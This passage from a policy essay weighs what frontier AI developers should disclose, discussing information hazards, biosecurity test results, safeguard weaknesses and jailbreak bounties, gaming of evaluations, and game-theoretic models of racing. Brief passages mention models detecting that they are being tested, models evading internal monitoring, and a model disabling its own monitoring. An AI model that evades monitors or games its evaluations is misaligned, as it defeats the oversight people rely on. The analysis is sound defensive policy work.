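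Publication does less harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often also justify publishing by saying that a rival team would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That advice suits lawmakers, because a disclosure law makes one decision for the whole field. Publishing a warning also does little good if everyone who could respond to it already knows about the danger.

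The risk from publishing a finding also depends on how many people could misuse it only after reading it. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a finding if they could. If 900 of them lack the skill or equipment even after reading it, and 20 would have worked it out alone, publication enables only the remaining 80. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle group the "Goldilocks zone", and its size depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled readers, while working code or model weights also help less skilled ones. Some defensive knowledge is also easy to use for attacks. For example, a description of a detection system can help people avoid detection.

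The risk of publishing a weakness also depends on how easily it can be fixed. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the system, which owners would have had to do building by building. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are even harder to change. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no company can change with a software patch.

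Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this on the features of each field, not on measurements. Their argument is about research papers, which can teach readers to build a system. A system card describes a system that a company has already built, so it usually gives attackers less help. They also consider only security benefits, but a disclosure that slightly helps attackers could still be worth making because it lets the public hold the developer to account.

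### Software flaws and biological knowledge

Software flaws are the easiest case for openness. A researcher tells the software's maker privately and agrees to wait, often for about a month, while the maker writes a patch. The maker can then send the patch to users over the internet, or fix the flaw at once if it is in a website. By the time the researcher publishes and attackers can read about the flaw, most users are protected from it. Publication still gives the remaining users a reason to install the patch and teaches other programmers to avoid the mistake. Setting a fixed publication date also discourages the maker from delaying the repair.

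The delay works because defences improve in the meantime, but when the information is how to make a dangerous pathogen, they may not improve at all. There is still no HIV vaccine after decades of work, so briefly delaying publication about a comparably difficult virus would leave people just as exposed as before. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the balance might favour publication where scientists could develop a treatment reasonably fast.

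A developer that withholds a biological detail this year can release it next year, but it can't take back a detail once it is public. Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of many extremely dangerous pathogens were already in the public domain, and they will stay there. Developers therefore have a good reason to wait when it is unclear whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh the risks.

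AI developers hold some information that becomes less useful for misuse once they fix a weakness, and some that doesn't. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. If it has released the weights, it can't change the copies other people have. Any dangerous biology the model can teach remains dangerous in both cases.

### Dangerous capabilities and the tests for them

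OpenAI openly declared a dangerous capability in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on 17 November with the company's latest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rated the model "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below "Critical". The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that sixteen of the card's pages cover biological capabilities.

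SecureBio, an outside evaluator, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test with its biological filters off, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The model's score excludes questions it refused to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

Publishing the model's virology test score probably helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers could have guessed the score, since Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar one, and they can't learn any virology from it. Health agencies and companies that make DNA to order can act on such a warning, and few of them could easily run the test themselves. Disclosure is riskier if the developer describes the capability too specifically, because naming the exact step at which a model excels draws attackers' attention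 to it. It is also riskier for a model that the company uses only internally, since a thief could learn from the disclosure which weights are worth stealing.

Some developers publish a conclusion about whether a model has reached a defined capability level. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model, explains that a CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Publishing the conclusion gives attackers almost no help, but critics can check little without more information.

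To check a developer's claim about a dangerous capability, a critic has to know how the developer measured it. Most of this information, such as the testers' hours and expertise, is safe to publish because it doesn't help anyone make a weapon. SecureBio, for instance, discloses that it tested several versions of a model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. The exception is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. SecureBio also discloses that OpenAI gave it suggestions for this, which readers should know because a test with poor elicitation understates the danger. But the suggestions themselves might work equally well for someone with bad intentions, so it is better not to publish them.

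Publishing test questions is especially risky. Readers can learn weapons-related biology from hard questions published with their answers. Even without the answers, the questions show which problems experts consider decisive. Vaccine developers, health officials and others working on defense have little use for them. Withholding the questions mainly hurts other evaluators, who can't judge whether they are any good.

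A second reason to withhold test questions, even harmless ones, is that publication can make their results unreliable. Developers train models on text from the web, so the next model may have seen the published questions and answers, and its score can rise without any gain in ability. On a test for dangerous knowledge, this would cause a false alarm. A developer could also train its model to refuse or fail the published questions while leaving the underlying skill intact, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, and familiar questions would presumably make detection easier. Delaying publication doesn't help as it does with software, because the evaluator has to write a new test whenever the old one is published.

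Two tests that Turner quotes from the card avoid some of these problems. In one, an outside firm had the model plan changes to the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI could describe that test without discussing a pathogen, though readers then have to guess how well the skill would carry over to pathogens. For the other, called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates whether each experiment supports a given hypothesis, and it can't have read the answer. OpenAI published the test's design but kept the experimental results private.

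This kind of secrecy has drawbacks. Unpublished experiments are hard to get, and 21 is a small sample. If each result supplied one yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random would usually get 6 to 15 right, so only a very large difference between two models would be informative. The answers also stop being secret as the academics publish their results. Most developers withhold the code and prompts for their capability tests. This is a fault in most subjects, but it is defensible for biological weapons if the developer describes the test well and an evaluator outside the company has seen the questions.

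### Safeguards and training methods

Of the information that could help people misuse a model, weaknesses in its safeguards are most like software flaws. A prompt that gets past a filter may need no skill to use, so publishing it could help many people who couldn't have found it themselves. But the developer of a hosted model can respond quickly and for all users at once, so it is worth delaying publication to allow time for that response.

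SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 followed this pattern. It received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model had refused only 2.1% of requests in one set of high-risk tasks, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. On 6 November SecureBio received updated versions, which refused every request with the filters still off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the weakness was in a second layer of protection. Publishing the 2.1% figure in December gave attackers little help, but it let everyone else know that this layer had failed in testing and that an outsider had reported the failure before release.

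Fixes to a model are often less complete than software patches. OpenAI reported in the card that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick past their refusals and that it had adjusted them in response, which thezvi reads as a partial fix. A technique that works against one company's model may also work against another's. So although a software researcher can usually publish the whole flaw after a month, an AI developer may have to withhold the technique for much longer, even if it reports that the weakness exists. In the meantime, people who find such techniques need somewhere to send them. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI ran a bounty programme for an earlier model, through which selected researchers could submit "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that defeat safeguards across many questions.

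Security is a weak reason for a developer to withhold information about a gap it has already closed. Anthropic first deployed models with filters to block biological weapons work in May 2025, but the filters did not cover a large number of contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, nobody could exploit the gap any longer, and the disclosure gave the public important information about how reliably the company had applied its own protections.

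Reports of attempted misuse need similar editing. In September 2026 Anthropic described a scientist who had used Claude to plan work that could have made a virus more dangerous. It did not name the scientist, the institution or the country, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) adds that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. An outline of such a case warns other developers and biologists, but a full account of how the scientist hid the purpose of the work would also teach others how to hide theirs.

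Developers can be much more open about how they trained a model to behave than about its safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) separates alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour in general, from safeguards, which catch specific violations. One alignment practice is to train a model to follow a written set of principles. Someone who reads the principles still doesn't know which prohibited requests the model would answer, because training affects behaviour diffusely and even the developers can't list the cases where it failed. A safeguard such as a filter has specific triggers, so a person who knows them also knows what the filter will miss. Researchers have also already published the main training methods, so attackers gain little from learning that a company uses one.

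A company may also worry that its own model could work against it. An exact description of the internal monitoring could help the model avoid detection, and a public document may end up in the training data of later models. A description of the training methods carries less of this risk, though not none. A developer that published a list of situations in which its training had failed would also be revealing its model's weaknesses.

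None of this justifies secrecy about safeguards in general. Anthropic has described in broad terms its protections against chemical and biological misuse, including real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. A developer can usually also disclose how often a safeguard fails in testing. The details to protect are those a person would need to get around the safeguard, such as its exact triggers and remaining blind spots.

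### Gaming published criteria

Publishing the criteria for a decision can also change how people behave. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, study algorithms used to evaluate people, such as loan and job applicants. They define gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that gets people good outcomes they don't deserve. A loan applicant is gaming the algorithm if she adds certain phrases to her application because she has learned that they raise her score, but not if she pays off a debt for the same reason, since that makes her a better borrower.

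AI users can game a filter by rewording a dangerous request, which is another reason not to publish its triggers. Developers can game a test by running it less thoroughly, and if the threshold is published, they know when to stop. If a rule treats a model as dangerous when it scores 50% on a test, a developer whose model scores 49% has a strong incentive not to try to elicit a higher score. Schools deal with the same problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam paper secret. A regulator could likewise publish the dangers it cares about and the kind of evidence it expects, while an evaluator chooses some of the tests without telling developers in advance.

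The worry about gaming is a weaker reason to hide a developer's own thresholds. Under California's law, each developer writes its own framework, so it already knows the criteria it might game. Hiding those criteria from the public would only prevent the people most likely to notice gaming from checking for it. Cofone and Strandburg warn more generally against taking claims about gaming at face value, because they can mask self-interest. They recommend disclosing patterns of error, which reveal how well an algorithm works without showing people how to cheat it. For an AI filter, that would mean publishing how often it misses dangerous requests and blocks innocent ones.

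### The case against secrecy

Many security researchers would find this too cautious. In their view, secrecy mostly keeps weak systems from being fixed, because attackers find the flaws anyway, while the customers and outside experts who would have demanded repairs never hear of them. Several AI researchers made this argument in the dispute over whether to release GPT-2. A team at the University of Washington built a fake news generator and published its code, arguing that defenders needed such a generator to study. Two students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

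Shevlane and Dafoe discuss an earlier analysis by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that openness helps defenders of open-source software because its flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers respond to them. An army, by contrast, keeps the location of its landmines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders. The safeguards on a public chatbot are more like software. Anyone can easily try thousands of prompts, so a developer should assume that people will find the weak points and shouldn't rely on a filter that works only while nobody understands it. For such safeguards, the objection is right that developers should build them to survive exposure and let outsiders probe them.

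This doesn't mean developers should publish every weakness at once. A developer is the main defender of its own model and already knows what it would disclose, so the security benefit has to come from other people. In some of the best examples, those people are skilled outsiders with private access. Charnock and colleagues describe how a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found other vulnerabilities in safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. Neither case required anyone to publish a working attack. The objection mostly fails for biological knowledge, because it depends on a fix that may not exist.

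The objection is more persuasive about motives. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who said that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they tend to see publication as a threat to security. Bostrom agrees that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, and made it a bestseller. A developer that withholds a detail as an information hazard should be able to say what kind of person could use it, and for what. It could not justify hiding the fact that it tested a model for only two days, because disclosing this would embarrass the company without helping an attacker.

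It also matters whether readers can see that something is missing. The contents list of an earlier Anthropic risk report has "Appendix redacted" in place of an appendix's title, and the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February report, discloses that its reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version. Readers of the public version still can't tell whether those cuts were justified, but they know that someone outside the company has read the missing passages.

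## Whether disclosure makes developers race

Facts that are useless to an attacker can still change what rival developers do. If a company reveals that an unreleased model can do much of its researchers' work, competitors may shorten their own safety tests to catch up. Competitive pressure that leads developers to trade safety for speed is called race dynamics. The worry applies most to facts about unreleased models, because outsiders can hardly learn those facts any other way.

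### Which kinds of openness tighten a race

A developer can be open about some things and closed about others. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals separately, because each has different effects.

He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good, at least if it didn't reveal too much else. Developers get constant feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether those systems are safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct them. He also welcomed openness about goals and governance, because a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it.

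Bostrom was warier of openness about code and science. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and leads shrink. Suppose making a very advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind, perhaps to a rival that skips the work. A developer with a small lead also risks losing it by using any safety measure that slows the system down. Bostrom thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it gives society time to prepare but might intensify the race.

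His concern was mainly with the last stages before extremely advanced AI. Research published long before then would probably have spread anyway, so early openness does little harm. But if a developer can still choose secrecy later, its openness now isn't a credible promise to share the benefits.

Leading developers already have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyses a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best competitor. A developer gains from opening its model if outside contributions help it more than the release helps that competitor. If outsiders' improvements would advance the developer by 3 units and the release would advance its strongest rival by 5, the developer keeps its model closed. Developers far behind have more reason to open their models, because the leaders have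 little to learn from them. A law that forced the leaders to publish code would therefore take away an advantage they now protect. The American frontier laws instead require safety frameworks and reports on models, so the harder question is how developers respond when they learn about one another's capabilities.

### A race between two developers

Bostrom wrote that openness about capabilities could worsen a race "in some models", and he had helped to build an influential one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a game with these rules:

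- Each developer has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions cost speed, so a developer's score is x − s. The highest score wins.
- The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

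Suppose two developers both know that one leads by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it an expected value of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The follower does better by overtaking when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, the highest level that gives the follower no reason to overtake, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more.

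With enmity at 0.8, the leader's safety falls in step with its lead:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

In the last row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just below 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the follower would overtake. If the leader chose 0.25 instead, both options would be worth 0.05, and the follower would gain nothing by overtaking. This matches the paper's rule that the top team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

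Under this formula, the effect of openness depends on what developers publish. Publishing methods shrinks the lead. Publishing goals may reduce enmity, and with a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5. Publishing capabilities changes neither the lead nor enmity, but developers learn how large the lead is, and the effect depends on what they would otherwise have believed.

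### Whether knowledge adds risk

The relationship between information and danger in the formulas of *Racing to the Precipice* is more complicated than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract concludes that danger rises as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own, which people who worry about disclosure could easily take as a general warning.

The paper compares three situations: developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. It draws capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking. For two developers, its formulas give these average chances of disaster:

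| Maximum capability (µ) and enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but no disclosure rule could create it. Armstrong and his co-authors could argue in 2013 that researchers were effectively ignorant of their own ability to build AI, because nobody knew how hard it would be. Today's developers test their models constantly, so they know their own capabilities. A lawmaker can only influence whether rivals know them too, and the last two columns show that sharing this knowledge sometimes raises the risk and sometimes lowers it.

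Disclosure changes which developers take large risks. A developer that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, so a dangerous winner usually emerges only if both developers are weak. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, even between two strong developers. Disclosure increases the danger when skill matters a great deal and enmity is high, but reduces it when skill matters less and there is less enmity.

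### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this game the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They write about two states competing for a dangerous military technology, but the structure is otherwise the same. The chance of winning rises with a competitor's lead in performance (capability minus safety), at a rate that depends on "decisiveness", m:

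chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

When m is low, luck matters a lot. As m rises without limit, the developer with the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety becomes the lead divided by enmity, as before.

Decisiveness matters most when two developers know that they are equally capable. In the original game their lead is zero, so they take no precautions at all. Here, if one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, c, its chance of winning rises by m × c/4. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs c/2. The gain and the cost balance when s = 2/(m × e). With enmity at 0.8 again:

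| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two equal developers | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 56% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

When capabilities are public in this game, competitors compete less if the gap between them is wide and cut corners if it is narrow. As decisiveness falls, cutting corners wins fewer races, so close competitors quickly become more careful. Risk falls more slowly when capabilities are private, because weak competitors still fear that they are behind, and a modest change in decisiveness barely changes their chances against a rival whose position they don't know. Public knowledge therefore becomes safer once decisiveness is low enough. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, this happens at about m = 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

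Another version of the model covers a race in which the loser can also cause harm. In the basic game only the winner's precautions matter, but AI companies that fall behind still train and release models. When the loser's precautions count as well, each competitor bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities, giving the two sides' precautions equal weight cuts safety by up to 45% at an enmity of 0.9. This effect raises risk whether capabilities are secret or public, so it isn't an argument for secrecy or for disclosure. It is a reason to care about the safety practices of developers behind the frontier, which a rule aimed only at the leaders would miss.

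### How well the games fit AI companies

Both games compare complete secrecy about rivals with complete knowledge, but AI companies already know something about their rivals. Anyone can test a released model, and nearly all the companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index already publish capability results. A disclosure rule mostly adds information about models that are not yet public, so its effect on racing, good or bad, should be smaller than the gap between the columns of the table above.

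Decisiveness is hard to measure for AI. Several companies have held the lead at different times, and those behind still earn large revenues, which suggests that a small lead decides little now. That could change if models begin to do most AI research, since a small lead might then grow by itself. Developers' beliefs about decisiveness matter as much as the facts. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty fell, the United States spent heavily to move faster. A disclosure that persuades developers that the end of the race is near could have a similar effect, even if it reveals nothing about who is ahead.

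The games also assume a single race in which neither side can respond to the other. AI companies compete again with every new model, so each can choose to hold back only if its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

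*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when such restraint could last without government intervention. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. A firm that starts racing gains a lead until its rival notices and races too.

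Secrecy makes breaking away more attractive. With a constant disaster risk of 0.75 and the profit and discount figures from one of the paper's examples, pacing forever is worth 0.40 times a firm's starting profit rate. Breaking away is worth 0.36 times that rate if the rival sees it at once and 0.44 times if the rival never sees it. Pacing can therefore survive in this example only if rivals detect a break quickly enough. The figures are illustrative, so they don't show how many months of delay would be too long for real companies. If the risk of disaster is low enough, firms race even with full transparency, and if it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay in detection. Between these extremes, transparency still doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing remains stable if each firm expects the other to race.

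This conflicts with the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* because developers can use knowledge about their rivals differently in the two games. In a single race, a developer that learns its rival is close can only defend itself by taking more risk, whereas in a continuing race it can also check that the rival is holding back and do the same. The case for openness about capabilities is therefore much stronger once developers want to slow down together. Amodei publicly called for such a joint slowdown in September 2026, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support.

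Partial transparency may still backfire. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop permanently but not pause. Each firm would like to stop second, because the one that stops later ends up ahead, and it can't be sure that its rival is rational enough to stop at all. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can undermine an early stop, because a firm loses little by waiting to see its rival stop first. With still faster detection, an early stop becomes stable again. The danger is probably smaller for temporary pauses, because they are easier to reverse.

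Developers that know little about their rivals may also overestimate them, in which case accurate disclosure would reduce the pressure to race. But much of that pressure has other causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of discounting the future, of disaster risks that fall on others, and of the contest itself. News about a rival mainly affects the last of these. A developer that is impatient and ignores harm to others would take too much risk even if it knew exactly where its rivals stood.

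### Evidence from past races and a laboratory

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with Cold War cases in which information did change a rival's speed. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, apparently hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States had 40 of these missiles, it had discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4.

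An accurate and believable count of Soviet missiles in 1957 might have slowed the American programme. Albert Einstein similarly said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the discovery in 1961 that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles didn't stop the American build-up, and the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. Correcting a rival's mistaken estimate may do little once factories, budgets and careers depend on the race.

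The launch of the Sputnik satellite in the same month made the United States speed up, whereas a believable missile count might have slowed it down. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. After the launch he gave the delayed American satellite project new urgency, and the first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later. This fits the theory's prediction that accurate public information speeds up a close rival.

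Emery-Xu and colleagues add South Africa, whose secret nuclear weapons programme set off no race, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries far behind the nuclear powers mostly accept their position. Each of the four cases covers a different combination of public or private information and a wide or narrow gap. The cases show that each mechanism is plausible, but not how often it operates. Other causes also affected the outcomes. For example, the treaty offers countries peaceful nuclear technology, so knowing the gap is only one reason they don't race.

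Product launches can have a similar effect among AI companies. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies will release products whatever the disclosure rules are, so requiring a report on the day of release should add little to the pressure. Reports required months before release are a greater concern.

A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence on how people react to rivals, though its participants were not running companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. The opponent's previous move was the strongest behavioural predictor of an unsafe choice, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risk. These results came from exploratory analyses, so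 they need a follow-up designed to test them, but they fit Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness. A typical system card contains both evidence that a rival is being careful, which may encourage care, and evidence that it is ahead, which may encourage risk.

### Announcing capabilities still in development

The Foundation for American Innovation commentary of October 2024 proposed that the public should learn when a frontier developer first observes a major new capability in a model. The developer's own safety plan would define what counts as major. The public would learn that a model had reached the capability, but not how. The developer could publish the announcement through the federal AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, which could keep the company's name secret.

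If a leading developer announced a capability without disclosing the method, rivals couldn't copy the method, so the announcement wouldn't directly shrink the leader's advantage. But rivals would still learn that the capability is achievable. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even a proof of concept can increase competition, which gives competitors a reason to hide one.

Anonymity would help less than it seems to. The commentary lists OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta as the companies that do most of the cutting-edge research. If only these four could have reached the capability, a company that hasn't reached it knows that one of the other three has, and rumours would often reveal which. An anonymous notice would also tell a rival that it is behind without telling it how far, and would leave out the facts most likely to calm it, such as that the company ahead has a good safety record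 or plans months of testing before release.

The objection is stronger for some capabilities than for others. Few companies would hurry to match a rival's model because it knows more virology, and health agencies could use the warning. But a model that can do much of the work of AI research could help its owner pull further ahead, so announcing it would suggest both that rivals are behind and that a small lead has become more decisive. In the race games, public knowledge does the most harm under these conditions.

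A public notice on discovery therefore makes sense for most dangerous capabilities but is risky for those that speed up AI research. For the latter, it would be safer for developers to report confidentially to the government first, then publish after a fixed delay or at release, whichever comes sooner. The fixed delay matters because the commentary objects to a situation in which only AI companies and a few senior officials know about a world-changing system. Bostrom also thought openness about capabilities would help society forecast risks and invest in solutions, which requires eventual publication.

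### Revealing computing power moved to AI research

A developer could also disclose how much of its computing power it uses for internal AI research. Trahan's November outline would reportedly add disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and this figure is relevant to those duties. If a company moves computing power from paying customers to its own research, it may have found that its models now make research much faster. Officials would want to know this before the results appear in a new model.

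For the same reason, competitors would want to know how a developer divides its chips. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research, then reverses the proportions, increasing its research capacity by half. A rival that reads this in a public report learns about the company's plans months before any product appears, and learns that the company values the research more than the revenue it is giving up. The rival might respond by moving its own chips to research, including those reserved for safety tests. Even if nobody races, publishing the figure puts the company at a commercial disadvantage because the information is valuable to competitors.

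The figure for total research computing could also mislead rivals. It includes safety work, and a company may use idle chips for research because customer demand has fallen. A rival that sees only the total may assume the company is stepping up capability research. Splitting the total into capability and safety research would help, but companies could relabel one as the other, and much of the work serves both purposes.

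Publishing the figure would still reduce the pressure to race in some cases. If rivals believe that a company has moved most of its chips to research when it has moved only a few, a reliable report would correct that belief. The figure would be even more useful to developers trying to slow down together. In the game that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a firm discovers a broken promise only when the rival's new model comes out. If that takes six months, the rival has had that long to get ahead. A monthly report on computing power could cut this to a month or two, but only if someone could check the report and tell ordinary research from work that breaks the promise.

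While developers are still competing freely, publishing each company's figure promptly would probably inform rivals more than it would help the public. A regular confidential report to the government would be better, with industry totals published later. The delay is needed because there are so few frontier developers that each could subtract its own figure from the total and make a fair guess at the others'. If developers agreed to slow down, however, each would need either prompt figures on the others or a monitor that they all trusted to report a breach.

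## What disclosure costs developers: trade secrets, reputation and lawsuits

Developers often oppose disclosure rules because the rules would harm them, but harm to a developer isn't always harm to society. Suppose a company spends $200 million finding a better way to train models, and a law makes it publish the method. If rivals can copy every such method for free, companies will spend less on developing new ones, and everyone loses the improvements they would have made. Now suppose the law makes the company publish a test in which its safeguards failed half the time. Customers leave and a regulator fines the company, but the customers who left have avoided a faulty product.

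The lost research counts against the disclosure rule, but the lost customers and the fine don't, because the risk of losing customers or being fined gives a company more reason to fix its safeguards.

If publishing bad test results hurts a company enough, it may stop running the tests that produce them, which can harm society too. Disclosure can also damage the reputation of a careful developer more than that of a careless one. If one developer reports 80 failures and a rival reports none because it never looked, customers may move to the rival.

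### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Not everything a company calls confidential qualifies. Cofone and Strandburg cite legal research which found that companies have learned to label embarrassing information a trade secret to delay or block demands for it.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest in the California Report that publishing a fact does a developer little or no harm if its competitors already know it. Leading developers test for many of the same dangers, and their staff move between companies, so a developer could hardly claim that rivals would gain from learning that it tests whether its models can help with biological weapons. Disclosing the exact mix of its training data could do more harm, because rivals may not know it and might copy it.

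The test identifies disclosures that would do a developer little harm, but it doesn't settle what to do about a fact that rivals don't know. Outsiders might urgently need evidence that a model had disabled its own monitoring, even if that evidence was new to every competitor. Bommasani and colleagues suggest disclosing sensitive commercial information to the government, provided that it can keep the information secure.

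Someone other than the developer also has to apply the test, since the developer has an incentive to claim that its rivals don't know the information. Cofone and Strandburg propose shifting the burden of proof. A suspicious pattern of errors would create a presumption in favour of disclosure, which the company could rebut by justifying its secrecy. Under such a rule, an AI developer might have to explain which competitors don't know the fact and what they would do with it.

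Even when a trade secret is real, the owner's loss is a poor measure of the loss to society. If copying costs the inventor $60 million in profit and earns a rival $50 million, most of the inventor's loss is a transfer to the rival. Cofone and Strandburg add that competitors can use what they learn to build something better. The loss to society is the value of the research that companies stop funding because they expect others to copy it, minus the value of what rivals build on the disclosed method. That could be more or less than $60 million.

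The US Constitution limits lawmakers' power to make companies disclose trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for revealing them. Monsanto had submitted safety data to get its pesticides approved. It could have a claim over data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted knowing that the agency might publish them. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A legislature therefore runs less legal risk if it decides at the start which filings will become public. The frontier AI laws avoid much of the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets.

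### What compliance costs

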